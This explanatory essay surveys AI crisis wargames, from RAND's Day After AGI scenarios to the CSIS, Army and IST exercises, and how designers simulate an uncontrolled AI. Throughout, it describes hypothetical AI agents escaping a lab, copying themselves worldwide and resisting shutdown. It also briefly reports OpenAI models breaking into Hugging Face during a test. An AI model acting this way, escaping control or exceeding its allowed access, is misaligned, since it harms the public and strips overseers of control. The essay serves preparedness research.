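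In an exercise based on a recommendation rather than a prediction, the organisers assume at the outset that a powerful government wants the plan to work. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to this assumption in the written scenario, arguing that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy requires. He reports that individual authors put the chance of Plan A at between 3 and 15 per cent. The objection also applies to the first game, which the humans won after the organisers had supplied the cautious government. The game could still show what such a government might achieve, but not how a country would come to have one.

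Friedman also cites the authors' estimate that the agreement would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 per cent a year, because

1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 0.063.

Over two years, the most that eight turns normally cover, the chance of serious trouble would be about 12 per cent. Players could sign a pause, see it hold until the session ends and count that as a victory, even though, by the plan's estimate, nearly half of such agreements would run into serious trouble later. To test a ten-year pause, designers would need much longer turns or a game that begins several years after the signing.

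### Larger and stranger versions

*The Endgame*, by D. Scott Phoenix, puts about 40 people into a similar situation for three rounds. A game designer who took part in a trial in Berkeley describes it in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*. Teams of three played AI companies, the US and Chinese governments, investors, the public and the AI. Phoenix had dropped the European Union because its players found little to do. The teams had no budgets or other limits except the facilitator's discretion, so a company could simply announce a new model, and China could announce a cyberattack.

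The United States and China went to war early. The three players who represented the public did little but complain for two rounds, then attempted a coup against the US government, which was still unresolved when the game ended. Some players were also unsure whether the AI team represented an independent superintelligence or criminals using powerful models, which matters because loss of control and misuse call for different responses. The designer proposed limiting each team's actions with resources such as chips, talent and money, and having the AI players start as spectators who gain powers as the companies build better models. In reply, a reader asked Kokotajlo how *The Endgame* compared with the *AI 2027* exercise, and hoped the rules of the *AI 2027* exercise would be published.

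The Warsaw exercise of September 2025 has a more direct connection to the *AI 2027* exercise. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, first ran the *AI 2027* exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. It then wrote a scenario about farming, tried it at a conference, revised it and ran it for 19 leaders of the animal movement. The AI Futures Project gave early guidance. The leaders played four rounds in three hours, in roles that matched their expertise. Sentient Futures has released the materials for others to use.

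The game opened in January 2029, as China introduced an AI-run system for farming caged chickens in China and parts of Africa. The US government banned cultivated meat in the first round. Campaigns against the Chinese system had little effect on African consumers, who could now buy cheap chicken. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI. Vegan employees at one AI company had gone on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and the strike worked briefly. Once AGI could do their jobs, the government ordered the company to fire them. A US-Chinese agreement to pause AI development soon collapsed, and by the last round the two countries were close to a world war.

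The participants concluded that their usual methods, such as public campaigns, would be too slow in such a world, and that concern about food supplies would outweigh concern for animals. Sentient Futures treats these conclusions as ideas for strategy and calls its own forecasting amateur. It reports that every run ended with escalation between the United States and China. All the runs used a format built around that rivalry. Next time, Sentient Futures says, it would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

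## What happened when US officials rehearsed an AI crisis?

In the *AI 2027* exercise, rival players cover a year or more of fictional time in an afternoon. In RAND's exercises for American officials and analysts, everyone is on the same side and the session lasts two hours. The crisis in the main loss-of-control scenario spans about a week of fictional time. The players usually act as the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet secretaries and agency heads in the National Security Council, and together recommend a course of action to the president.

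RAND calls the format "Day After AGI" and runs it on a platform named Infinite Potential. The basic design comes from an older RAND method, the "Day After" exercise, which RAND Europe has also used with officials in three countries, according to Shamir and colleagues. RAND's Rich Girven wrote in autumn 2025 that his team had run the AGI exercises 52 times, using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players each time. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, the number of simulations is now in the hundreds.

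"The goal is not prediction but preparedness," Girven wrote. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They think the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so uncertain, that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policies adopted in advance. They expect policy to develop in response to crises and want officials to have plans and tools ready when one comes, so they ask players which capabilities and playbooks are missing.

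An exercise designed to find what a government lacks will produce a list of gaps, so a long list doesn't show that the government is badly prepared. The details are more useful, especially when a player who knows an agency well explains why it could not carry out an order.

### Two hours and two turns

Each session has ten to sixteen players. An expert first briefs them on invented intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and they can ask questions. The facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, then leads a discussion of the country's goals, its options and their possible consequences. RAND's writers supply the crisis and also some of the options, which they present as the work of the players' fictional staffs.

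In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse. The players hear another briefing and advise the president again. The final review of their decisions sometimes includes *backcasting*, which means working backwards from the crisis to find ways to prevent it or limit the damage.

RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are much as they are today, apart from any changes specified in the scenario. Players therefore need no preparation, because a Treasury official, for example, can rely on what she already knows about the Treasury. But the assumption also means that the country faces a much more dangerous AI without having had time to improve its defences, so players were always likely to conclude that current capabilities are insufficient.

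Smith and colleagues kept the exercise short so that they could repeat it with many kinds of people, because nobody knows which expertise an AI crisis would call for. As a result, players give advice but never see anyone carry it out. Nobody plays China, an AI company or the public. If the committee recommends working with Beijing, no Chinese player can refuse or demand something in return, as happened in the *AI 2027* games with cautious governments.

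### The Robot Insurgency scenario

The scenario begins in late 2025 or early 2026, after a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the United States. According to an intelligence assessment, there have been similar attacks around the world and the attacker is unknown. The committee has to decide how to act despite this uncertainty, and how to prevent another attack. It considers military options against the suspected states and, because an AI is also a suspect from the start, shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents.

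All four groups that played the scenario in 2025 argued about who had carried out the attack and wanted to know whether more were coming. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. But they doubted that the United States could shut down so many machines at once, and they did not know which ones were most at risk.

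The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are damaging economies, armed forces and society as they spread through digital systems worldwide and take over factories.

Every group now wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. The players' ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment with a burst of energy. They also wanted to understand the agents' motives and psychology, partly in the hope of communicating with them. All the groups thought it vital to cooperate with other countries, including China. Many players thought the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

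That pessimism is largely due to the timing. The players learn that they are facing a loss of control only after the agents have reached systems all over the world, so the exercise reveals little about the earlier period, when a company or government might still contain an escaped AI. A version that began with a few agents on one company's computers would test different decisions, including whether the company would tell anyone.

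### Who took part

RAND held the four sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Most of the players were analysts:

| Players | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
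| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in Exercise 4. In Exercise 3, nine junior analysts, two senior analysts and one government staff member played the cabinet. Smith and colleagues write that every group included principals, but this does not fit their own figures for Exercise 3.

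RAND invited serving and former officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations. In two of the groups, some players had direct experience of the posts they played. Most of the serving officials were civil servants, though several military officers also took part.

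RAND first invited people whose current or last office dealt with AI policy. It then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people whom other guests recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. The groups therefore had both technical and non-technical members. This way of choosing participants probably also made the groups better informed about AI, and more willing to take a loss of control seriously, than a real committee convened at an hour's notice.

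### How notes became findings

In each session a note-taker recorded the issues the players discussed, the capabilities and playbooks they asked for, and the needs they only implied. If a group spent ten minutes arguing about whether the power companies would obey an order, for instance, the note-taker might record that it needed a way to coordinate with companies. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then reviewed the notes and judged which questions the players' decisions had depended on.

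This method can pick up problems that nobody at the table stated clearly. It also relies heavily on the analysts' judgement, and Smith and colleagues do not describe any check on whether two people would draw the same conclusions from the same notes. They often say whether a subject came up in one, two or all four exercises, but not how many players held a given view or how many groups finally advised the president to mobilise the armed forces, shut systems down or call Beijing.

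They also combine the results of all four groups, although the table shows that Exercises 3 and 4 had very different players. The junior analysts and the officials may have wanted different things. Two groups are too few to settle that, but even a short description of any differences would help readers judge whether the findings come from the players' experience in government.

### Three suspects and two ways to treat China

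The central finding is that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would confront China if it had launched the attack, for example by trying to prevent further Chinese moves in the Taiwan Strait, but would want its help against an uncontrolled AI. If terrorists were responsible, the players might want a broad international coalition that included China.

For two of the three suspects, the US would therefore need to cooperate with China, and the hardest choice is whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner. The players thought doing both would be very difficult. A government that is rapidly moving forces towards the Taiwan Strait cannot easily ask Beijing to share information about its computer networks.

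A simplified calculation shows what such a committee would have to agree on. Suppose that confronting an innocent China would do three times as much harm as cooperating with a guilty one, and let p be the probability that China is guilty. The expected harm is 3(1 − p) from confrontation and p from cooperation, so confrontation is better only if

p > 3(1 − p), which means p > 0.75.

If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 0.5. But two players who both put the probability at 0.6 could still disagree about what to do if one fears a needless war more and the other fears a second attack more. Better intelligence helps by moving the probability towards 0 or 1, where their disagreement about harms matters less.

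Players in all four exercises therefore suggested investing in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks. The culprit's identity was important partly because RAND designed the exercises to withhold it and asked the players to deal with the uncertainty. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative because it does not depend on how long the uncertainty lasts. Tracing an attack also has limits. By the second turn, the players knew the culprit, but many still doubted that they could do much about it.

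While the culprit was unknown, the groups looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures avoid the choice about China, but players expected their emergency measures to have serious effects on the economy and society, and asked for estimates that nobody could give them. A government that isolates a data centre that hospitals depend on may regret the decision, whoever launched the attack.

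### What the players wished they had

Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five playbooks that the players wanted. For many of these, they say in how many exercises the subject came up:

| What players wanted | Exercises that raised it |
|---|---|
| Faster tracing of AI-enabled attacks | 4 |
| Selective shutdown of vulnerable machines | 4 |
| A way to counterattack the AI agents | 4 |
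| Backups for critical infrastructure | 4 |
| A private channel to China about uncontrolled AI | 4 |
| A plan to keep developing AI for cyber defence | 4, from at least some players |
| A plan for communicating with the public | 2 |
| Secure communications | 1 |

These numbers are a poor guide to importance. All four groups recommended responses that would require coordinating with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telephone and internet systems. If that group was right, most of the other items would be hard to use without secure communications.

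*Selective shutdown* means turning off the most dangerous or vulnerable machines without turning off everything. To do this, a government would need to know which robots, vehicles and control systems are in use, who can switch them off, and what would stop working as a result. Players trying to decide what to unplug fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was too general. Companies, including foreign manufacturers, would have to take part. Some players wanted physical switches built into the machines, because an AI that controls a robot's software might block a remote command. In the two exercises that discussed such switches while backcasting, players also raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop a dangerous car would let it stop any car, and a thief who obtained the codes might be able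 to do the same.

Players also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. This might mean capturing a copy of the agents, finding out where they came from and whether anyone owned them, and judging whether the attack was an accident. Many players noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. Some suggested a government team, while others suggested an arrangement with AI companies that officials could activate at short notice. Either way, the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for much of its information.

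The players wanted backups for critical infrastructure that could replace compromised systems in areas such as finance, food and health care. This need is less specific to AI than the others because the backups would also help after an ordinary cyberattack. That makes spending on them easier to justify before anyone knows how likely a loss of control is.

Some of the requests are in tension. Players wanted a private channel to China for coordinating against uncontrolled AI, but also ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. They wanted to isolate suspect data centres, but also to develop new AI defences quickly, which would take a great deal of computing power. Anyone writing a playbook would have to decide which aim takes priority, and when.

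Two groups discussed what the public should do, but neither reached agreement. Some players favoured a form of civil defence in which people might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Players also asked for rules of engagement, the instructions on when and how armed forces may use force, because they had none for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

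None of this shows that the items on the list would work. Four runs are too few for statistics, and RAND had no comparison group, such as players who knew from the beginning that an AI was responsible. Smith and colleagues propose some of the missing tests, in which players could trace the attack quickly, start with better-protected infrastructure, or criticise a finished playbook. If players who could trace the attack quickly chose the same responses as those who couldn't, the case for prioritising fast tracing would be weaker. RAND's team also says it needs many more runs of each scenario before it can judge which policies are best.

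### Other scenarios

*Two Moonshots* tests how the United States would respond to a race to AGI. RAND ran it six times, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. The players had to judge whether each claim was believable, and their answers depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Some definitions require only that an AI match humans at every intellectual task, while others require that it be able to rapidly become far more capable than humans.

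In *Two Moonshots*, committee members who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Members most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American research or slow down China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players often proposed investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. No AI escapes human control in this scenario, but these decisions could make an escape more or less likely.

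*Cyber Surprise* concerns a sudden crisis in cyberspace, as its name suggests. Girven lists "cyber-shock" and uncontrolled AI agents as separate emergencies that RAND's players have faced. In autumn 2025 he said the scenario would have its own after-action report.

*Viral Uplift* tests the response to biological misuse. Players face the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, as well as several states and other groups racing to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players debated whether AI had made an existing threat worse or created a new kind of threat. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against a dangerous virus whether or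 not an AI had designed it. Players in *Robot Insurgency* also asked for defences that do not depend on knowing the cause.

*Business and Civil Society* is set outside the Situation Room. Its players act as leaders of companies and civil society groups who face problems caused by AI, according to a summary in Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026). In November 2026, RAND published *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis of this scenario and a related one, *Economic Crisis*. It covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job faster than existing support systems could cope. These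 job losses could happen even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want.

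## Which other governments, militaries and companies have held exercises?

RAND Europe ran its "Day After" sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The sessions used a scenario about criminals. Most other documented exercises outside RAND's American series also concern people who attack with AI or attack an AI system. The main exception, a simulation at a Washington symposium in April 2025, opened with a suspected loss of control.

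### A national champion in trouble

At the start of the European exercise, criminals are using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players act as cabinet members of a state that has funded the company behind the model and publicly backed it as a national champion.

That connection also gives them some influence. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block accounts, tighten the model's safeguards or withdraw it, and a government that pays the company can press it to do so. In the second turn the organisers removed this influence by introducing a competitor that was as capable as FlowGPT, had few safety constraints and was *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run it. No company can recall the copies, and users can strip out any safeguards. Restricting FlowGPT would now mainly inconvenience its lawful customers, since the criminals could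 switch. Better protection for critical infrastructure would still help, because a well-defended water plant is harder to attack with any model.

An AI that had copied itself around the world would pose a similar problem, since no single company could switch it off. But the officials were practising for misuse, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would handle an AI that resists being stopped.

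Shamir and colleagues report that players spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. Nobody had settled when a wave of AI-enabled attacks stops being a routine operational problem and becomes a national crisis. The players wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. A hypothetical threshold would be two hospitals losing their computer systems in the same week. Such a threshold would save time during a crime wave, but it would help less against a misaligned AI that stayed hidden, because nothing would cross it until the AI acted.

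Acting against FlowGPT's developer was politically difficult because ministers would have to admit that they had failed to supervise a company they had promoted, and accept the economic cost of moving against a strategic asset. In *Two Moonshots*, RAND's American players often proposed public investment. The European players faced a possible later drawback of such investment, which is that a government with a stake in a company becomes reluctant to regulate it.

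The players also had no trustworthy way to judge FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they relied on assessments that the developer supplied voluntarily and might have slanted. They asked for independent technical expertise in government, and saw public funding and procurement as ways to obtain more information from developers. But funding a company to get access to its test results can also make a government less willing to act on bad ones. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisers, already tests models for the British government, so it had reason to welcome the request for independent expertise.

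The players also disagreed about which countries should receive intelligence about the attacks. Some options would have kept it within small groups of trusted countries, while others would have shared it widely, even with potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The players found that national agencies could not decide what to protect first because they had no baseline assessment of how exposed their systems were. They were more definite about public communication, preferring specific advice for the most exposed organisations over broad warnings or silence.

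### Who calls whom

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had already rehearsed the information sharing that the European officials found lacking. In June 2024, it held a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, with more than 50 experts from American agencies, foreign governments and companies. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Participants worked through a cyberattack on a system that uses AI, rather than an attack by an AI.

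Clayton Romans, a CISA official who worked on the agency's partnership with industry, told Axios that the exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact at each company after an AI incident, and helped the companies learn whom to contact in government. This is a modest result, but a list of contacts is useful in almost any emergency, however advanced AI turns out to behave.

The second exercise tested a playbook that CISA had already drafted, whereas RAND's players had asked for playbooks that did not exist. CISA ran the exercise with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their systems, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It explains how AI developers, providers and users can voluntarily share information about incidents.

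In *Thoughts*, josephtlucas praised the way CISA ran the first exercise but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. He recommended asking what information each party lacks and what it would gain by taking part. A loss of control makes those questions harder, because a hacked company usually wants help, while one whose own model has escaped may fear lawsuits, regulators and competitors. A voluntary playbook lets that company decide whether to report. An exercise in which the AI company had something to hide would test the playbook much more severely.

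### More freedom for military AI

On 27 April 2026, the US Army held a half-day exercise at the Pentagon, called AI TTX 2.0, to look for ways to give AI more independence. It invited 14 senior executives from technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. In the scenario, set during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an adversary uses AI to attack the Army's networks continuously and adapts faster than human defenders can respond. According to the US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, helped design the exercise.

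The session was closer to a seminar than a wargame. Each executive suggested how to handle the attack, and officers and officials then asked questions. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026) explains that the organisers did not try to simulate the fighting step by step. Afterwards the Army planned to try out promising tools within 30 to 90 days, choosing from products that companies had already developed. The executives giving advice therefore worked for companies that might sell the Army those tools.

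Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 points, none about a product. The most important for his command was deciding how much risk to accept from AI agents. His staff began working on a scale that might let agents act with less human involvement in wartime than in peacetime.

The scenario makes a strong case for such a policy because it assumes an attack too fast for people to handle. The danger comes from the adversary's AI, and the defenders' AI appears mainly as a remedy. Another turn could test the risk from the defenders' own AI. For instance, an Army agent might mistake a supply network for a compromised one and cut it off during a deployment. The players would then have to decide who may overrule the agent and how quickly. Without such a turn, an exercise can show why commanders want autonomous agents, but it can't show whether they could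 keep control of them.

### Congress against an AI opponent

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of Congress on 21 July 2026. Republican and Democratic members of two House committees played the American side. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, which shares the agent's name, the scenario begins in summer 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantines Taiwan. American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need.

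The lawmakers did not know whether Beijing intended to pressure, blockade or invade Taiwan. They also had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse, according to a press account quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026).

Unlike the Army's seminar, this game had firm rules. Each side distributed tokens over ten targets. Five were physical or traditional, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved AI and data, and included *prompt injection*, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

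In the first move, the Americans spread their defences, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. In the second, the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs. The agent attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT firms that connect shippers with their customers. By the third move, while the Americans were still trying to defend everything, it was attacking the data that AI-enabled logistics systems use to schedule and route cargo.

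The game's rules account for some of the lesson CSIS draws about Chinese strategy from this sequence, because any attacker that understood them would look for thinly defended targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on each of ten targets. An attacker that sees or guesses this can put five tokens on each of four targets and win all four. It loses none of the other six, because the defender's two-token lead there is too small to win.

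CSIS also says that the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but one game can't establish that. The attack on the ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, but the agent was trained largely on past Chinese operations and doctrine, so some resemblance was to be expected. A better test would compare the agent's moves with those of human China specialists, or with operations that were missing from its training data. CSIS, which has an interest in the matter because it built such an agent, recommends that Congress fund more games with them and try out draft laws against them.

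That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a cybersecurity test. CSIS cites the incident as one sign of a new age of cyber strategy. No foreign government had ordered that attack, but in the game the lawmakers faced a state with recognisable military aims. They practised deterrence and defending supply lines, and did not have to consider whether anyone controlled the attacker.

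### A suspected escape from a laboratory

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, designed and ran a simulation at a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. It opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments such as China's. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the exercise.

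The scenario starts earlier than RAND's *Robot Insurgency*, when the AI may still be inside one company or may not have escaped at all. Players must decide whether to believe the report, how to contain the system and what they may legally do. If the government waits for proof, it could lose its best chance to contain the AI, but a false alarm might lead it to seize control of a private company for no reason.

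The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese AGI breakthrough. Real intelligence may well be this confusing, but a team that focused on China might have been responding to the suspected escape, the interference or the race to AGI.

The institute lists the questions that the teams struggled with, but not what they decided. It concludes that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and writing one that covered every threat seemed impossible to him. A playbook might therefore do better to settle a few things in advance, such as who may enter a company's data centre, than to anticipate every scenario.

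The Institute for Security and Technology later published a report about loss of control. *Q&A* (2026), the institute's newsletter interview about the report, suggests that people would probably lose control of an AI gradually at first. A time-pressured simulation rehearses the last part of such a process. Earlier, a company might spend months giving its AI agents more access while its staff check the agents' work less often, and no one would call an emergency meeting about that.

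### Rehearsing the backlash

AI companies would be the first to know about many such incidents. The most detailed recent account of their preparations, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately gaming out how the public and politicians would turn on them after an AI catastrophe. The executives think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The attack could come from a swarm of AI agents that breaks out of a company's internal tests, or from a person who misuses a model already on sale.

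The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut down AI. They also expect this to be difficult, because the economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. The companies' planning focuses on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Many industry insiders told Curi in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

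Curi mentions no roles, turns or adjudication, so "gaming out" may mean little more than discussion. Planning for the political reaction is reasonable for any company that expects a disaster, but it doesn't reduce the damage. Curi also doesn't say whether engineers at these companies practise finding an escaped model, revoking its access to computers and warning the government, or whether they know who may order a shutdown outside working hours. Such drills may well exist. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment.

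### Smaller exercises and gaps in the record

Some exercises have involved people outside national government. In Virginia, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, worked with Fairfax County on scenarios in which AI tools already on the market delay or shut down emergency services. *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* reports that participants also looked at how AI could damage public trust in first responders. At Georgia Tech in April 2025, players representing governments and AI companies faced AI-enabled pathogens spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China closed the borders and brought back pandemic lockdowns, which caused confusion and economic trouble elsewhere. The simulation's director, Parv Mahajan, said he could not have predicted this. Exercises can be useful for producing such surprises, but one player's decision is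 weak evidence of how the Chinese government would act.

| Organiser | Players | Crisis | Type | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Senior officials in three countries, as cabinet members | Criminals exploit FlowGPT, then an open-weight rival appears | Misuse | Main disputes and priorities for preparation |
| CISA, two exercises | AI companies and government in the first; AI companies and infrastructure operators in the second | Security incidents involving AI systems | Ordinary cyberattack | A voluntary playbook for sharing information |
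| U.S. Army | 14 technology executives, with officers and officials | AI-enabled attacks on Army networks | Misuse by a state | Plans to test tools and to review the autonomy of AI agents |
| CSIS | Members of Congress against an AI agent | Chinese cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis | Misuse by a state, with ordinary cyberattacks | The course of three moves, and policy proposals |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Symposium participants, as US agencies and foreign governments | Suspected escape at an AI company, then signs of foreign interference | Loss of control, mixed with a race | General lessons, without the teams' decisions |
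| Anthropic, OpenAI and others, according to Curi | Company executives | Public and political revolt after a catastrophe | Aftermath of misuse or loss of control | None from the companies |
| Center for AI Policy and Fairfax County | Local emergency services | AI tools disrupt emergency response | Misuse | A short summary |
| Georgia Tech | Participants as governments and AI companies | AI-enabled pathogens and cyberattacks | Mainly misuse | A short account of play |

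Public evidence from Asia is scarce. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) write that Chinese authorities now see AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics and natural disasters. Chinese regulations already require companies to assess models before deployment and to report incidents, but Zhang and colleagues consider the country's preparations for an AI emergency underdeveloped. Chinese officials may still have rehearsed for one without disclosing it, since governments often keep exercises secret. Even at the congressional game in Washington, reporters had to leave the room before play began.

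## How can people simulate an AI that nobody controls?

Designers of loss-of-control exercises have no records of how an AI more capable than any person behaves, whereas CSIS could train its Red Kraken agent on records of earlier Chinese cyber operations. Nobody the designers invite can think as such an AI would, so they need a substitute. A person, a team or an online crowd can play the AI. The facilitator can let the AI succeed in ways nobody can explain, or the organisers can keep it silent and show only its effects. Dice can determine its goals or whether it is safe. Each method leaves something out, and many designers combine several.

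### Substitutes for a superhuman mind

A person playing the AI can react to the other players. If they cut off a data centre, the AI player can change plans, offer a deal or blame somebody else. But the player lacks the AI's ability, as Adler admitted of his own plans. One person can also follow only a few ideas in half an hour, while a real system might run thousands of copies of itself for months.

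A loss for the human team in such a game is therefore more informative than a win. If the team loses to a person of ordinary intelligence playing the AI, and the facilitator ruled fairly, it would probably have lost to a more capable AI too. A win shows only that the team could beat one person who had an afternoon to plan. The person playing the AI may also act out of human habit, holding back so that the game isn't over by the second turn, or choosing a dramatic plan over a dull one that would work.

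If a team plays the AI, it can pursue several plans at once, and a larger group can pursue more. A reader of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggested giving the role to an online audience, which could think and communicate much faster than the players in the room. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* proposes a Dungeons and Dragons-style game in which all the players are the AI, or a society of AIs. That would be a good way to learn how a takeover might look from the AI's side, but the game master would have to invent the humans' mistakes.

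A crowd playing the AI has trouble agreeing and keeping secrets. Several hundred strangers voting on each move may behave more like a parliament than a single mind, although this matters less if the scenario has many AI agents with different instructions. Secrets can leak because anyone in the crowd can message a friend on the other side.

In another approach, the AI player names an aim, such as getting a copy into a foreign data centre, and the facilitator announces that it has worked without anyone explaining how. This makes sense if a superintelligence would find methods that nobody in the room can imagine. But without a method to examine, the defenders cannot look for its weak point or find out whether better encryption would have stopped the copy, so the exercise cannot help them choose between defences.

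Designers can soften this by giving the AI advantages, such as extra actions or better odds, instead of victories. They could also let the AI player read the other teams' private plans before moving. This imitates an opponent that is very good at predicting people, and those teams can still respond by making plans that work even if the AI knows them.

A silent AI, like the one in RAND's *Robot Insurgency*, appears only in briefings. Every group faces the same AI, and its behaviour doesn't reflect the personality of a person playing it. But it can't react to the players by exploiting a quarrel over China, lying low until the inspectors leave, or answering the message that some of RAND's players hoped to send it. A silent AI therefore suits an exercise about how a government organises itself better than one about containment, where much depends on what the AI does next.

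Another difficulty is that nobody knows what an advanced AI would want or whether it would be safe. Adler's game and Intelligence Rising both use dice to help with this. Military wargames have used dice to represent uncertainty since the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel in 1824, according to *Kriegsspiel dice* (Heinemann, 2024). *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) mentions that the Prussians also had tables of data on the casualties to expect from musket fire at a given range. Nobody has a comparable table for misaligned AI, so if a designer gives the AI a one-in-three chance of sharing human values, that number is the designer's opinion. Somebody also has to decide what the AI does after a roll settles what it wants.

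An exercise about finding and containing a suspect model probably works best with a combination of a roll for the AI's aims, a small team to play it, and extra actions to represent its greater ability. The silent version is more practical for officials who have two hours.

### How fast the AI grows, and what players know about it

The AI can improve on a fixed timetable or in response to what the players build. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* favours the second option. Each new model would earn money for its company but might be dangerous, and by about the sixth level of ability the AI players would be almost unstoppable. The designer thinks an even contest from the first turn would be boring and a poor analogy for the real danger.

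A fixed timetable makes groups easier to compare. But unless the facilitator adjusts it, companies that agree to slow down gain no time, and players may conclude that slowing down is useless.

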